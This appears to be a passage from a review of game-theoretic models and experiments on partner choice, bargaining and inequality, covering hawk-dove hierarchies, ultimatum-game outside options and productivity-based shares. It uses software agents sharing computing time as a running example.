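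The cycle needs both partner choice and changing ranks. If agents are paired at random, bullies keep their visitors and their income, so they stay on top when ranks are updated. If agents can choose partners but ranks are fixed, bullies lose their visitors but still win fights.

Over a long simulation, the cycle makes earnings practically equal, and each agent spends about 5% of its time at each of the twenty ranks. Foley and colleagues found that an agent could earn enough to reach the top only from the bottom rank, so some agents swung between the extremes while others mostly moved around in the middle. At any given moment the agents are still unequal. None of them holds back from bullying, and their earnings even out because they take turns at it.

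These turns lead to fights because, when a host becomes aggressive, the others find out by visiting it and losing. About 11% of interactions are fights, compared with 31% under random pairing and very few when ranks are fixed and agents can choose whom to visit. At *f* = 0.6, if all other encounters follow the convention, fights lower the population's total payoff by about 6% at the 11% rate and about 18% at the 31% rate.

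The cycles are shorter when *f* is higher, because winning fights tempts agents into aggression sooner, and longer when agents forget slowly. At the usual rate of forgetting, a host that stops providing payoffs loses almost all its weight with a former visitor in under 500 rounds, before the next re-ranking. Foley and colleagues also tried a rate a hundred times slower, at which a payoff takes nearly 7,000 rounds to lose half its influence. A new bully would then keep many of its visitors through several re-rankings. Cycles lasted longer than the full million rounds in a quarter of these simulations at *f* = 0.4, but in only 1% at *f* = 0.7.

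An agent present for only part of a cycle benefits little from long-run equality. Foley and colleagues suggest that slow changes in social ties could explain why the rich so often get richer in real societies, even though people can in principle change whom they deal with.

The cycle also depends on weak agents being able to earn by giving way. To test this, Foley and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from every payoff when they calculated ranks, but not when the agents learned, because the learning rule can't handle negative payoffs without modification. When the amount was equal to *dh* or larger, a host that gave way gained nothing towards its rank, and the cycles disappeared. Ranks then drifted more or less at random. The host-guest convention still emerged, although some top-ranked agents kept switching between hawk and dove at home. Random drift might also even out earnings eventually,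 but agents would no longer lose power because they bullied others.

### Advantages that shrink and advantages that don't

Whether isolation would weaken an AI agent depends on where its advantage comes from. An agent that pays for its computing from its own earnings resembles the agents with changing ranks. In the shared-machine example, if the other agents stopped offering the bully slots, it might have to switch to a cheaper model and would then start to lose. Advantages that come from dealing with others, such as a reputation or up-to-date knowledge of the market, would probably fade similarly.

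A trained capability is closer to a fixed rank. A model that negotiates better than the others doesn't get worse at negotiating when they avoid it. Its developer may earn money from millions of users elsewhere, so losing nineteen agents' business would hardly affect the developer's budget for the next version. Being avoided would also do little to weaken an agent whose owner covers its losses. The fixed-rank results are the better guide in these cases. The weaker agents can maintain a convention among themselves, but they still have to give way whenever the strong one approaches them.

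New releases can also change the ranking, regardless of how the strongest agent has treated others. If the upgrades are for sale, the agents that have earned the most can buy them first. In the model, these are the popular hosts at the bottom of the ranking, so an agent that has done well by giving way could become the next bully.

### Other models of avoidance

Later work gives some support to the idea that strong fighters end up isolated, but it uses different games and different kinds of avoidance. *Game theory elucidates how competitive dynamics mediate animal social networks* (Dubois, 2024) has the closest parallel, though it does not cite the work of Foley and colleagues. In its model, eighteen animals, six each of high, intermediate and low fighting ability, compete for food with those they are connected to. Both animals lose something by fighting, and the stronger one always wins.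 An animal can play hawk, dove or "assessor". An assessor first sizes up its opponent, then attacks if the opponent is weaker and backs off if it is stronger. The opponent can start eating while it is being sized up.

Every animal starts out connected to every other. Dubois picks a pair at random, breaks their tie (or restores it if it is broken), and works out each animal's best tactics in the new network. Dubois keeps the change if it improves the average success of animals with the same fighting ability as the one making the choice. After 100 steps, the strongest fighters always had the fewest ties, and the weak were more likely than the strong to be connected to animals like themselves.

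How far the weak should go in avoiding the strong depended on whether the strong could tell whom they were facing. Suppose the food is worth 10 and an assessor's opponent gets to eat 1 before the assessor decides. A weak animal that plays dove then gets 5 from another weak dove, 1 from a strong assessor and nothing from a strong hawk. When assessors lost this little food, the weak did best to cut their ties to everyone stronger. When assessors lost a lot of food and fights did a lot of harm relative to the food's value, the strong didn't always attack, and the weak could gain by staying connected to them.

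In the model, neighbours also protected animals from predators, so an animal that cut ties lost some protection. Greater danger led to slightly more ties but didn't change how much animals of equal strength kept together. But field studies of guppies in Trinidad have mostly found that the fish sort themselves more strictly where predators are common. Dubois suggests that the model doesn't reproduce this because it leaves out the extra risk to an animal that looks different from the rest of its group.

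In Dubois's model, ties run both ways, so an animal that stops dealing with a strong neighbour also stops that neighbour from dealing with it. The strong then have to compete mainly with each other, whereas in Foley and colleagues' simulations they go on visiting the weak. Having few ties doesn't in itself reduce how much a strong animal eats, because Dubois calculates its average payoff per encounter. It loses out only because it meets fewer weak opponents.

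The final networks probably hadn't settled, either. Eighteen animals have 153 possible ties, and in 100 random draws about half of them are never drawn. So the finding that strong fighters have the fewest ties is better evidence of how the networks were changing than of where they would end up.

Another model also suggests that speed matters. *Sharp thresholds limit the benefit of defector avoidance in cooperation on networks* (2021) uses the snowdrift game and lets cooperators leave a patch of habitat where they meet defectors. In its opening example, cooperators gathered in one of two connected patches when individuals moved between them fast enough. The players differ in strategy, not strength, and they leave a place instead of choosing a partner, so this result doesn't directly contradict Foley and colleagues. But it suggests that their finding about very slow partner learning may not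 carry over to other forms of avoidance.

Models also differ on the effect of group size. Some macaque species, such as the rhesus, have strict hierarchies, while others, such as the Tonkean, are much more equal. *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* uses a hawk-dove model to study such differences and links equality to small groups. Foley and colleagues, by contrast, found much the same results in populations of 20 to 500 agents, apart from somewhat longer cycles in the larger ones. A likely reason is that a visitor in their model doesn't have to learn about everyone; it only needs to find a few hosts that play dove, and a large population has plenty of those.

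Even when ties run both ways, the weaker side can't be sure its refusal will last. In Dubois's model, a weak animal can break a tie with a strong one, but if the strong animal later gets to choose, it can restore the tie without the weak one's consent.

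## Rejecting offers: how the next-best partner sets the share

An agent that can only avoid a bully still has to give way when the bully comes to it. To see what it could gain by turning the bully down, suppose the two agents divide the time on the shared machine instead of fighting over it. The strong agent proposes a split, and the other accepts or rejects it. The strong agent's advantage is now that it makes the proposal.

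### A responder with nowhere else to go

Economists study this situation with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way; otherwise, neither gets anything. In a game over 10 euros, a responder who cares only about money does better accepting 1 euro than rejecting it. A proposer who expects this has no reason to offer more, so keeps nearly everything.

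People don't play like this in the laboratory, where responders regularly reject low offers, as Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) note in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*. One possible explanation is that responders make mistakes that cost them little. A responder who rejects 1 euro loses 1 euro, while a proposer who offers 1 euro to someone holding out for 2 loses the 8 euros they would have kept by offering 2. Responders' mistakes may therefore persist longer than proposers' mistakes, which gives proposers a reason to offer a little extra.

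Akdeniz and van Veelen found that models based only on this difference don't fit laboratory results. The models predict that responders who accept any offer are the most common, and that each higher minimum acceptable offer is rarer than the one below it. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that an evolutionary explanation needs some way for responders to benefit from rejecting offers. One such way is the prospect of a better offer from someone else.

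### Where the outside option comes from

Suppose the proposer in an ultimatum game is dividing a sum worth 1, and the responder could get 0.3 elsewhere. The responder will reject anything less than 0.3, and the proposer has no reason to offer more, so it offers 0.3. The responder's outside option therefore determines the whole division.

In many models, the modeller chooses a value for the outside option. For example, biologists use models of reproductive skew to work out how much breeding a dominant animal must leave to a subordinate to keep it in the group, and they treat the subordinate's prospects elsewhere as a fixed number. Such models can explain why the dominant animal leaves something, but not why it would leave exactly half.

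The economist Ariel Rubinstein (1982) showed how two bargainers can come close to equal shares without any outside option. In Rubinstein's game, a responder who rejects an offer makes the next one, and each round of delay multiplies the value of the sum by a discount factor δ. (This δ is unrelated to the forgetting rate in Foley and colleagues' model.) Let *v* be the proposer's share. The responder could reject and become the proposer one round later, which is worth δ*v* now, so the proposer has to offer δ*v*. It keeps *v* = 1 − δ*v*, which gives

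*v* = 1/(1 + δ)

At δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 0.53 and the responder 0.47. At δ = 0.5, they get 0.67 and 0.33.

In this kind of bargaining, an outside option often makes no difference. A responder who can expect 0.47 by continuing to bargain gains nothing from a rival offer of 0.3, because both sides know the responder wouldn't take it. *Decentralized Matching with Transfers* reports a similar result, using a bargaining model and experiments in which people find partners and divide what they earn. Outside options affect bargaining power there if, under equal splits, two people could both gain by leaving their partners for each other. Average payoffs in the experiments largely matched the model's predictions.

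In Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard's (2011) model, the market determines the outside option. A responder who rejects an offer meets someone new and plays the same game again, with the proposer chosen at random each time. Each player would get half the sum on average in the next game, so neither will accept much less than half now. If finding a new partner multiplies the expected payoff by δ, the proposer has to offer δ/2.

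This result depends on the roles being assigned at random. A bully has a lasting advantage, so it would make the proposals whichever partner it had. It would also have better prospects elsewhere than the agent it was bargaining with.

### When the strong agent always proposes

Debove, Baumard and André (2015), in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, tested whether equal division survives this change. Each agent in their model is strong or weak for life. When a strong agent meets a weak one, the strong one proposes with probability (1 + φ)/2, so both are equally likely to propose at φ = 0 and the strong agent always proposes at φ = 1. Two agents of equal strength are equally likely to propose.

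In the simulations, single agents meet at random at a rate β. If the responder accepts the offer, the two agents are unavailable to others until they separate, which happens at a rate τ. If the responder rejects it, both go back to looking for partners and lose only time. The higher the ratio β/τ, the less time they lose relative to the length of an interaction. At 100, an interaction lasts about a hundred times as long as the search for a partner, and at 0.01 the search takes about a hundred times as long as the interaction.

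Agents inherit their offers and the lowest offers they will accept, with separate values for each combination of strong and weak. Those that earn more have more offspring. Each agent gets its strength level at random at birth.

Debove and colleagues started with strong agents that offered nothing to weak ones and let the population evolve for 8,000 generations, with φ = 1 and equal numbers of strong and weak agents. When β/τ was 100, offers to the weak rose to nearly half, as high as strong agents' offers to one another. When β/τ was 0.01, strong agents kept offering the weak very little.

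The researchers then made weak agents scarcer and populations smaller, while ensuring that agents still lost little by rejecting an offer. Strong agents still offered about half when only 5% of the population was weak. Population size had some effect, but divisions were nearly equal even among 50 agents.

Debove and colleagues suggest that an offer can also stand for a proposer's reputation, so a responder who knows how the proposer has treated others can accept or reject that proposer without an explicit offer.

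### How large the offer is

Debove and colleagues also analysed a simpler version of the model, in which each rejection multiplies an agent's expected payoff by δ. With φ = 1, their assumptions give a short formula for the offer. Let *x* be the share of weak agents in a large population, and *G* what a weak agent can expect from its next encounter.

- With probability *x*, it meets another weak agent. Either of them may propose, so it gets 1/2 on average.
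- With probability 1 − *x*, it meets a strong agent, which offers just enough to be accepted. That is δ*G*, the value of rejecting and searching again.

Therefore *G* = *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)δ*G*, which gives

*G* = (*x*/2)/(1 − (1 − *x*)δ)

The strong agent's offer is δ*G*:

| Share of weak agents | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
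| 5% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The formula matches the pattern that Debove and colleagues report. The offer approaches half as δ approaches 1, and the share of weak agents matters more when agents lose a lot by rejecting an offer.

With 5% weak agents, the offer is 0.16 here but was about half in the simulations, because agents there lost much less by searching. An interaction lasted about a hundred times as long as a search, so one more search lost an agent about 1% of an interaction's value. That corresponds to a δ of about 0.99, where the formula gives 0.42. So a small minority of weak agents gets nearly equal shares only if they lose almost nothing by looking for another partner.

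Weak agents who make up half the population can get a share of at least 0.45 only if they lose no more than about 5% of their expected payoff with each rejection. If they make up 5% of the population, the limit is about half a percent.

Never getting to propose to a strong agent matters less. If the proposer were chosen at random, the offer at δ = 0.9 would be 0.45 instead of 0.41.

Strong agents still earn more overall. With equal numbers of strong and weak agents, a strong agent averages 0.55 per interaction at δ = 0.9 and a weak one 0.45. At δ = 0.5, the strong agent earns twice as much, 0.67 against 0.33. If strength were inherited, these differences would probably make weak agents rarer over generations. Each remaining weak agent would then find it harder to meet another weak agent and would get lower offers. Debove and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out.

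### Why weak agents need one another

A weak agent in this model can expect to earn exactly what it would by rejecting every strong agent until it met a weak one. This would take one rejection on average if half the population is weak, and nineteen if only 5% is. A strong agent has to match the value of holding out, even though no agent needs to hold out once the offers are high enough.

Debove and colleagues conclude that an agent's best opportunity matters more than its average one. They argue that a weak agent can use the prospect of dealing with even one other weak agent to bargain with strong agents. That is right when waiting barely reduces the value of a deal, but at δ = 0.9 the best opportunity is worth much less if it takes nineteen rejections to reach.

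A weak agent with no other weak agent to deal with has no bargaining power. It never proposes, so its outside option is another meeting with a strong agent that has no reason to offer anything. The formula gives an offer of zero for any δ below 1.

This could easily happen in a small population. If each of 50 agents had a 5% chance of being weak, a weak agent would have no other weak agent to partner with about 8% of the time. Debove and colleagues varied population size and the share of weak agents separately, so their tests don't cover a small population with few weak agents.

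The agent at the bottom of a strict ranking has the same problem. Suppose that twenty agents have different ranks, as in Foley and colleagues' model, and the higher-ranked agent in each pair always proposes. If every agent holds out for the value of its next encounter, the offers at δ = 0.9 are:

| Rank of responder | Offer from a stronger agent |
|---|---|
| 17 | 0.44 |
| 18 | 0.41 |
| 19 | 0.32 |
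| 20 | 0 |

The nineteenth agent does fairly well because it sometimes meets the twentieth and takes everything. The twentieth always has to respond and never gets anything. Debove and colleagues also simulated a continuous range of strengths and found that agents facing a stronger partner still got about half on average. But that average doesn't show how the very weakest did. Agents in that version could also adjust their demands only in proportion to strength.

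Weak agents do much better on the shared machine with one bully and nineteen equals. Each has eighteen possible weak partners and only one strong one, so the bully would have to offer a weak agent about 0.45 at δ = 0.9, and 0.24 even at δ = 0.5. In Foley and colleagues' simulations, the bully could still visit these agents and take the larger share. The power to reject offers removes that advantage, as long as the agents have a better alternative.

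In the simulations of Debove and colleagues, an agent deals with one partner at a time, so accepting a poor offer means missing a better one. An agent that could deal with any number of partners at once would lose nothing by accepting a tiny share from each, and strong agents would then have no reason to offer it more. Software agents can often negotiate in parallel, but they would still have a reason to reject poor offers if they were dividing something scarce, such as their own budget or computing time.

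The model also assumes that two weak agents together produce as much as any other pair. This is false if stronger agents are also more productive, a case that *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017) considers.

### Blocked deals and forced deals

In the 2015 model, strength gives an agent an advantage only within an encounter. Debove and colleagues state that equal division would not evolve if strong agents could stop weak ones from cooperating with each other or force them to interact.

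Suppose that strong agents block some fraction of the deals between weak agents, who then have to search again. In the formula, this changes the offer exactly as reducing the share of weak agents by that fraction would. If half the population is weak and the strong agents block nine in ten of these deals, the offer is the same as if only 5% were weak. It falls from 0.41 to 0.16 at δ = 0.9, but only from 0.49 to 0.42 at δ = 0.99. So when searching again reduces an agent's payoff very little, strong agents have to block almost all of these deals to lower the offer much.

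If strong agents block all deals between weak agents, the weak can still reject every offer, but they gain nothing by doing so because the strong offer them nothing and they have no deals with each other to fall back on. If strong agents instead force weak ones to accept their offers but leave deals between weak agents alone, a weak agent gets nothing from the strong and half from each weak partner, which averages 0.25 when half the population is weak. In this model, the weak are therefore worse off when they can't deal with each other than when they can't refuse the strong.

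Debove and colleagues expect blocking to be rare because a strong individual would have to keep track of whom its partners were dealing with, and would spend most of its time guarding them instead of producing anything. This is plausible for animals and for people in small groups, but less so for software agents that meet on a single platform, where the operator may be able to block deals with one rule.

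The researchers also speculate that a lack of partner choice could help explain inequality in modern societies, for example under monopolies, and in farming and herding societies, where inequality has ranged from mild stratification to despotism and slavery. Slavery fits the model particularly well because enslaved people can neither refuse their owners nor freely deal with others.

### What people do when they can choose

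In experiments where people divide money and compete to be chosen as partners, they often become too generous or too selfish to split it equally. *Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (2015) examined why, using a behavioural experiment, simulations and a game-theoretic model. All three led to the conclusion that partner choice produces fairness only when people have equal outside options.

If two interchangeable people need the same partner, each can try to win that partner by accepting a little less. *Decentralized Matching with Transfers* notes that standard theory predicts this competition can drive their payoffs down to zero. The division becomes less equal because the partner has more choice than they do.

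This is consistent with the model of unequal partners. Strong agents in that model have better prospects than weak ones, but the difference nearly disappears when agents lose little by searching for another partner, so the strong end up offering half. As δ approaches 1, strong and weak agents can both expect half from their next encounter. At δ = 0.5, a strong agent can expect twice as much as a weak one, and the offers are far from equal. In both results, unequal strength is compatible with equal shares only if it doesn't give the strong much better alternatives.

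People also seem to consider their alternatives when deciding whether to stay with a partner. In the 2024 experiments in *Social environment-based opportunity costs dictate when people leave social interactions*, participants spent five minutes at a time in groups of virtual partners. Every 3.5 seconds, the current partner divided a new pot of credits, and the participant could stay or spend time moving to someone else. Both the partners and the groups varied in fairness. As the title says, the opportunity costs set by the group dictated when people left. Participants could only receive offers, and partners weren't competing to keep them, so the experiments don't show whether people's departures would make partners fairer.

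The ability to change partners is only one explanation for why people share equally. *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game* reviews 36 models from the past 30 years and finds no consensus among researchers.

Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* offers a recent alternative. Two players each demand a low, medium or high share of a good, such as 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units out of 10. If the demands add up to no more than the total, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Some players care only about their own share, while others also dislike any gap between the two shares. Partners play repeatedly and learn from each other's past choices. Torsell found that players who dislike inequality do better on average and eventually take over the population under a wide range of evolutionary processes.

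Players in Torsell's model can get a fair share without changing partners. But they are equally strong, and both get nothing if negotiation fails. The result therefore doesn't show that a dislike of inequality would spread among agents that could always impose their terms.

### Bargaining power from other sources

Even if partner choice determines what people get, they may not consider the result fair. In *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013), Baumard, André and Sperber argue that human fairness evolved through partner choice. DeScioli (2013) replies that, on this theory, judgments of fairness should follow supply and demand, yet people often consider prices in competitive markets unfair. This objection is to the theory's account of moral judgment, so the model could still be right about the shares. But it is a good reason not to assume that whatever share the market produces is fair.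 For example, when weak agents make up 5% of the population and δ is 0.9, they get a share of 0.16, and no strong agent gains by offering more.

Bargaining power also has sources that models of partner markets leave out or assume to be equal, such as urgency. The formula uses the same δ for everyone, but only the weak agent's δ affects what a strong agent has to offer it. With equal numbers of strong and weak agents, a weak agent whose deadline reduces its δ from 0.9 to 0.5 should expect 0.17 instead of 0.41, even if plenty of other partners are available. The more impatient side also gets less in Rubinstein's game.

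A responder can also gain from committing to reject low offers, even without another partner to turn to. Akdeniz and van Veelen discuss a model by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and colleagues (2000), in which proposers can find out how little a responder has accepted before. A responder that accepts low offers then attracts more of them, so it can benefit from a reputation for rejecting them. Debove and colleagues object that offers in this model stop at half only because of an added rule that players can't demand more as responders than they offer as proposers. Without such a rule, commitment favours whoever can commit more credibly, which may well be the stronger side.

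Agents also need to know what their alternatives are worth. The simulated populations had thousands of generations to evolve suitable demands. An agent new to a market may accept 0.2 because it doesn't know others are getting 0.4. A strong agent that has seen many more deals would have an advantage over the newcomer even if both were free to leave.

The threat of harm may matter most for bullying. In Debove and colleagues' model, a rejected proposer simply goes away. Suppose that a strong agent could instead punish each rejection, so that the weak agent lost an amount *c*. The strong agent would then have to offer only δ*G* − *c*, and *G* itself would fall because every later meeting with a strong agent would carry the same threat. Solving for the offer gives

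offer = (δ*x*/2 − *c*)/(1 − (1 − *x*)δ)

With equal numbers of strong and weak agents and δ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.2 reduces the offer from 0.41 to about 0.05, and a penalty of 0.225 reduces it to zero. The strong agent doesn't have to carry out the threat if the weak one believes it and accepts.

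## When the stronger agent is also the more productive partner

A bully in a hawk-dove contest takes more of the prize without making it larger. Others lose little by avoiding it, because the prize is just as large with a weaker partner. But an agent that runs on a better model may also produce more, for example by finishing a joint job sooner or winning a contract that its partner could not get alone. Agents that avoid it give up that extra output, so they may accept terms they would refuse from an equal.

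Suppose two weak agents produce 1 together and split it evenly, which gives each an outside option of 0.5. A weak agent and the strong one together produce 2. If there is one strong agent and plenty of weak ones, the strong agent can offer slightly more than 0.5 and keep almost 1.5, or three quarters of the total. The weak agent is better off accepting. The same outside option secured an equal split when the strong agent's deals were worth only 1.

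The power to refuse therefore guarantees a weak agent a certain amount, which is a smaller share when the product is larger. Switching costs also reduce the amount itself. In a market with nineteen equals, one strong agent had to offer 0.45 at δ = 0.9 and 0.24 at δ = 0.5. These offers depend only on what weak agents can earn with each other, so they stay the same when the strong agent's deals are worth 2, but they are then only 22% and 12% of the total.

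Even the amount a less productive agent earns may be less secure when agents work in teams. *Competitive Many-to-One Matching* (2026) models firms that each hire many workers. In this model, a worker's wage may fall when higher-skilled workers become more productive, which doesn't happen when each firm hires only one worker.

### Shares in proportion to output

The 2017 model of Debove and colleagues suggests that partner choice should lead to unequal shares of this kind. It works much like their model of equal division, except that each agent produces either 1 or 2, and a pair's output is the sum of its members'. Each member is equally likely to propose the division.

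When agents could find new partners quickly, the less productive ones evolved to offer the more productive ones 66% of the output. The more productive ones offered 33% in return, and equals split evenly. The outside option again explains these splits. Two more productive agents make 4 together, or 2 each, and two less productive agents make 2, or 1 each. A mixed pair makes 3, just enough to give the more productive agent 2 and the less productive agent 1. Under any other split, one of them would do better with a partner of its own kind.

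If outputs add up in the same way in the earlier example, the weak agent contributes 0.5 and the strong one 1.5. A three-quarters share for the strong agent is then proportional to its contribution, even if the deal looks one-sided.

As in the earlier model, responders received little when agents needed a long time to find new partners. Even unproductive proposers then kept most of the output when paired with a productive partner. Neither productive nor unproductive agents had a lasting advantage in making offers, though. A strong agent that produced more and made all the offers would presumably get more than its proportional share whenever switching partners took a long time.

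The result also depends on outputs adding up. Let *W* be the output of two weak agents, *S* that of two strong ones and *M* that of a mixed pair. If searching costs nothing and equals split evenly, a weak agent won't accept less than *W*/2 and a strong one won't accept less than *S*/2. They can make a deal only if

*M* ≥ (*W* + *S*)/2

If the two sides are equal, only the proportional division is acceptable to both agents. If *M* is larger, there is a surplus to bargain over, and it should go to whichever type is scarcer. When weak agents outnumber strong ones, some weak agents must pair with each other, and any of these would accept slightly more than *W*/2 from a strong agent. If *M* is smaller, no division satisfies both agents, and strong agents pair only with each other.

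### When the strong prefer each other

Rubin and O'Connor (2018), in *Discrimination and Collaboration in Science*, examine such cases among researchers who share credit. They start with a population where every pair produces 10 units of credit. Members of the same group split it evenly, but in mixed pairs a norm gives the majority member 6 and the minority member 4. Researchers can have only a limited number of collaborations. They can end one on their own but need the other researcher's consent to start one.

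Minority members dropped their mixed collaborations whenever they could find a partner in their own group. As long as the minority was large enough for its members to fill all their places with one another, at least 95% of collaborations ended up within groups, so hardly anyone was subjected to the unfair norm, though it still existed.

This escape can disappear when one group is more productive. Rubin and O'Connor consider established and less established researchers, again with a 60:40 split in mixed pairs:

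| Credit produced by two established, mixed and two less established researchers | Established: own group or mixed | Less established: own group or mixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 12, 10 | 7.5 or 7.2 | 5 or 4.8 | Both stay with their own group |
| 15, 14, 10 | 7.5 or 8.4 | 5 or 5.6 | Both prefer mixed pairs |
| 18, 13, 10 | 9 or 7.8 | 5 or 5.2 | The established refuse |

In the second case, the less established researchers could refuse the unequal split, but refusing would leave them 0.6 worse off. In the third, they would gladly accept it, but nobody offers it to them. A fairer norm wouldn't help them, because a mixed pair produces only 13, and the two sides could get a total of 14 by staying apart.

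Making mixed pairs more productive can bring the groups together, but on unequal terms. If all same-group pairs produce 10 and funding raises the output of mixed pairs to 14, a minority member who gets 40% of a mixed pair's output receives 5.6. The member accepts because an equal split within the group would give only 5. Rubin and O'Connor point out that this creates a tension between diverse collaboration and equity, since nobody accepted the smaller share while the groups worked separately.

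The most direct evidence that free choice can hurt the weak comes from an experiment with people. Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023), in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, put 336 participants into groups of eight for 24 rounds. Each participant received 75 or 25 units per round and had a productivity factor of 1.7 or 1.3, and every group had two people with each of the four combinations. In each round, participants met in pairs and decided how many units to put into a shared fund. The experimenters multiplied each contribution by the contributor's factor and divided the fund equally between the two. Participants always earned more from a unit by keeping it than by contributing it, but the pair earned most if both contributed everything.

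In half the groups, the experimenters rotated partners so that everyone met each type equally often. In the other half, participants ranked the four types at the start of each round, and a computer matched them by mutual preference. They knew their partner's type but had no record of how that person had behaved.

If everyone contributed everything, two people with both advantages would earn 127.5 each per round, and two with neither would earn 32.5 each. A mixed pair would earn 80 each. Compared with pairing with their own type, the advantaged person would earn 47.5 less and the disadvantaged person 47.5 more.

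Participants ranked people with both advantages first in 65% of all rankings, and people with both advantages were paired with each other in 73% of rounds. People with neither advantage were paired with each other in 67% of rounds, although they ranked their own type first in only 17%. A pairing between someone with both advantages and someone with neither lasted 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 9.7 for two people with both.

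Free choice did help to sustain cooperation. Contributions fell over time with assigned partners but stayed fairly stable when people could choose. However, participants contributed 71% of their units when paired with someone who had both advantages, and only 51% when paired with someone who had neither. Stallen and colleagues found no credible difference in the population's total earnings, but the distribution changed a great deal:

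| | Start | Assigned partners | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with both advantages | 38% | 33.6% | 51.8% |
| Share of people with neither | 12% | 20.2% | 9.0% |
| Gini index (0 means perfect equality) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The figures for the start refer to endowments, and the others refer to what the shared funds generated. The latter can't include everything people earned, because a 9.0% share would then be about 560 units per person, and nobody finished with fewer than 608. *Partner choice in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, the research team's summary for general readers, compares the 0.44 with the Gini index of highly unequal countries. That comparison probably exaggerates the inequality, since total earnings would have been less unequal. Even so, people with neither advantage earned about 142 units less in total under free choice than with assigned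 partners, while those with both earned about 327 more.

The rules didn't let disadvantaged participants offer a larger share to attract a better partner. Even if they had, someone with both advantages would have needed 127.5 of the 160 units that a mixed pair generates with full contributions to accept such an offer. That would have left the disadvantaged partner with 32.5, the same as in a pair of two disadvantaged people. Bargaining could therefore have produced mixed pairs without making the disadvantaged participants any richer. Assigned pairs helped them because their partners had to share equally and could not leave.

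In a larger experiment, reported in *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, Melamed, Simpson and colleagues (2022) placed 1,080 people in 40 networks, where they started with about four partners each and could see how others had behaved. In each round, participants chose how much to give to all their partners. Every three rounds, they could drop one partner and propose a link to someone new, who had to agree. In some networks, gifts from wealthier people were worth more to recipients.

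In these networks, participants gave more to wealthy partners, and wealth had about twice as much influence on whom they chose as new partners. They decided whom to drop mainly by how cooperative that person had been. Across the experiment, 15.5% of participants lost all their partners. The risk was higher where people started with unequal wealth and wealthy people's gifts were worth more, even though participants in these networks cooperated more. However, the final Gini index of wealth was only about 0.016 higher when wealthy people's gifts were worth more, a difference that could be due to chance.

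Weak partners may also get less help in a crisis if they are easy to replace. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, considers an agent whose partner may be about to drop out. Suppose the partnership is worth 1 per round and has a 90% chance of surviving each round, but help would guarantee that it survives the current one. Unseen help is worth up to 1 to the helper if the partner is irreplaceable, but only 0.2 if the helper has an 80% chance of finding a substitute. Barclay's model treats partners as equals. But in a market with one strong agent and many weak ones, the strong agent can replace any of the others, while they can't replace it. It would have little reason to help a particular one survive unless others were watching.

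### A poor, fair partner or a rich, stingy one

People don't always choose the partner who can pay them most. *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (Raihani and Barclay, 2016) reports an online experiment in which "dictators" received either $2.50 or $0.50 and gave another person 50% or 20% of it. Other participants saw what two dictators had done and chose which one they would receive money from in a second game.

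A rich, stingy dictator gave $0.50, twice as much as a poor, fair one. The chance that the dictators' wealth would switch before the second game was either 10% or 50%. If dictators kept giving the same percentage, which 90% of them did, choosers could expect these amounts:

| Chance of a switch | Rich, stingy dictator | Poor, fair dictator | Choosers with a preference who picked the poor, fair one |
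|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.46 | $0.35 | 57% |
| 50% | $0.30 | $0.75 | 86% |

When wealth was unstable, most people chose the partner who would pay them more. When it was stable, 57% of those with a preference gave up an expected $0.11 to deal with the fairer person. Raihani and Barclay suggest that they may have wanted to punish the stingy dictator by keeping them out of another game. The 57% doesn't differ significantly from an even split, but even that would be far from what people would do if they cared only about money. When both dictators were fair and wealth was stable, 90% of those with a preference picked the rich one.

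With these amounts, the poor, fair dictator becomes the better choice once the chance of a switch exceeds about 18%. A weak agent might likewise do better with a fair partner if the ranking is likely to change soon, for example because of a new model release. It would need to know how potential partners have treated others. Participants in Stallen and colleagues' experiment did not have this information. It is less clear how much money people would give up for fairness. Raihani and Barclay note that much larger differences in wealth could change the result.

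### Whether a proportional share is a fair one

Debove and colleagues define equity as reward according to contribution, and they cite experiments in which people divide joint earnings according to talent, effort and the resources each person invested. These are different grounds for a larger share. In the 2017 model, agents receive their productivity at random at birth, so an agent that gets 66% has done nothing to earn it beyond being the more productive partner. The model can explain why such a division would persist, but it doesn't show that the agent deserves it.

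Vahed and Sanfey (2026), in *Psychological and computational evidence that merit is a constructed evaluative process*, tested how people judge output that depends on unequal opportunity. They paid players to count zeros in tables of digits. Players with easy tables completed 178 on average, and players with difficult ones completed 17. In one study, 122 impartial judges then divided $1 between the two players in each pair. The judges knew how each player had done overall and compared with others who had the same kind of table.

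The judges disagreed about what counted as merit. About 25% mainly favoured the players with easy tables, who had produced more, while 18% favoured those with difficult ones. Another 19% rewarded whoever had done well for their type of table. The remaining 39% largely ignored the information. When the players shared money, 43% favoured people given difficult tables. Players who had faced difficult tables did this more often (47%) than those who had not (38%).

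Even people who know that an advantage is unearned disagree about whether it justifies a larger share. For software agents, the productivity gap may depend mostly on which model each owner can afford. A proportional division would reward the owner of the better model for buying it and help pay for the next one, so the gap could widen over time even if every deal were proportional.

### Would people restrict free choice?

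In *Decision-makers self-servingly navigate the equality-efficiency trade-off of free partner choice*, Snijder, Stallen and Gross (2024) used the same four types to study how people would pair others. Of their 500 participants, 400 received a type, ranked potential partners and said how much they would contribute with each. The other 100 had no stake in the game. All 500 then created two types from the available endowments and productivity factors, and formed pairs.

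When outsiders created one type with both advantages and one with neither, they most often paired the two types together. Participants who had neither advantage did the same. Those who had both were more likely to pair each type with itself, which earned them more. Participants were choosing what they considered good combinations, so the experiment didn't test whether they would support taking away other people's freedom to choose.

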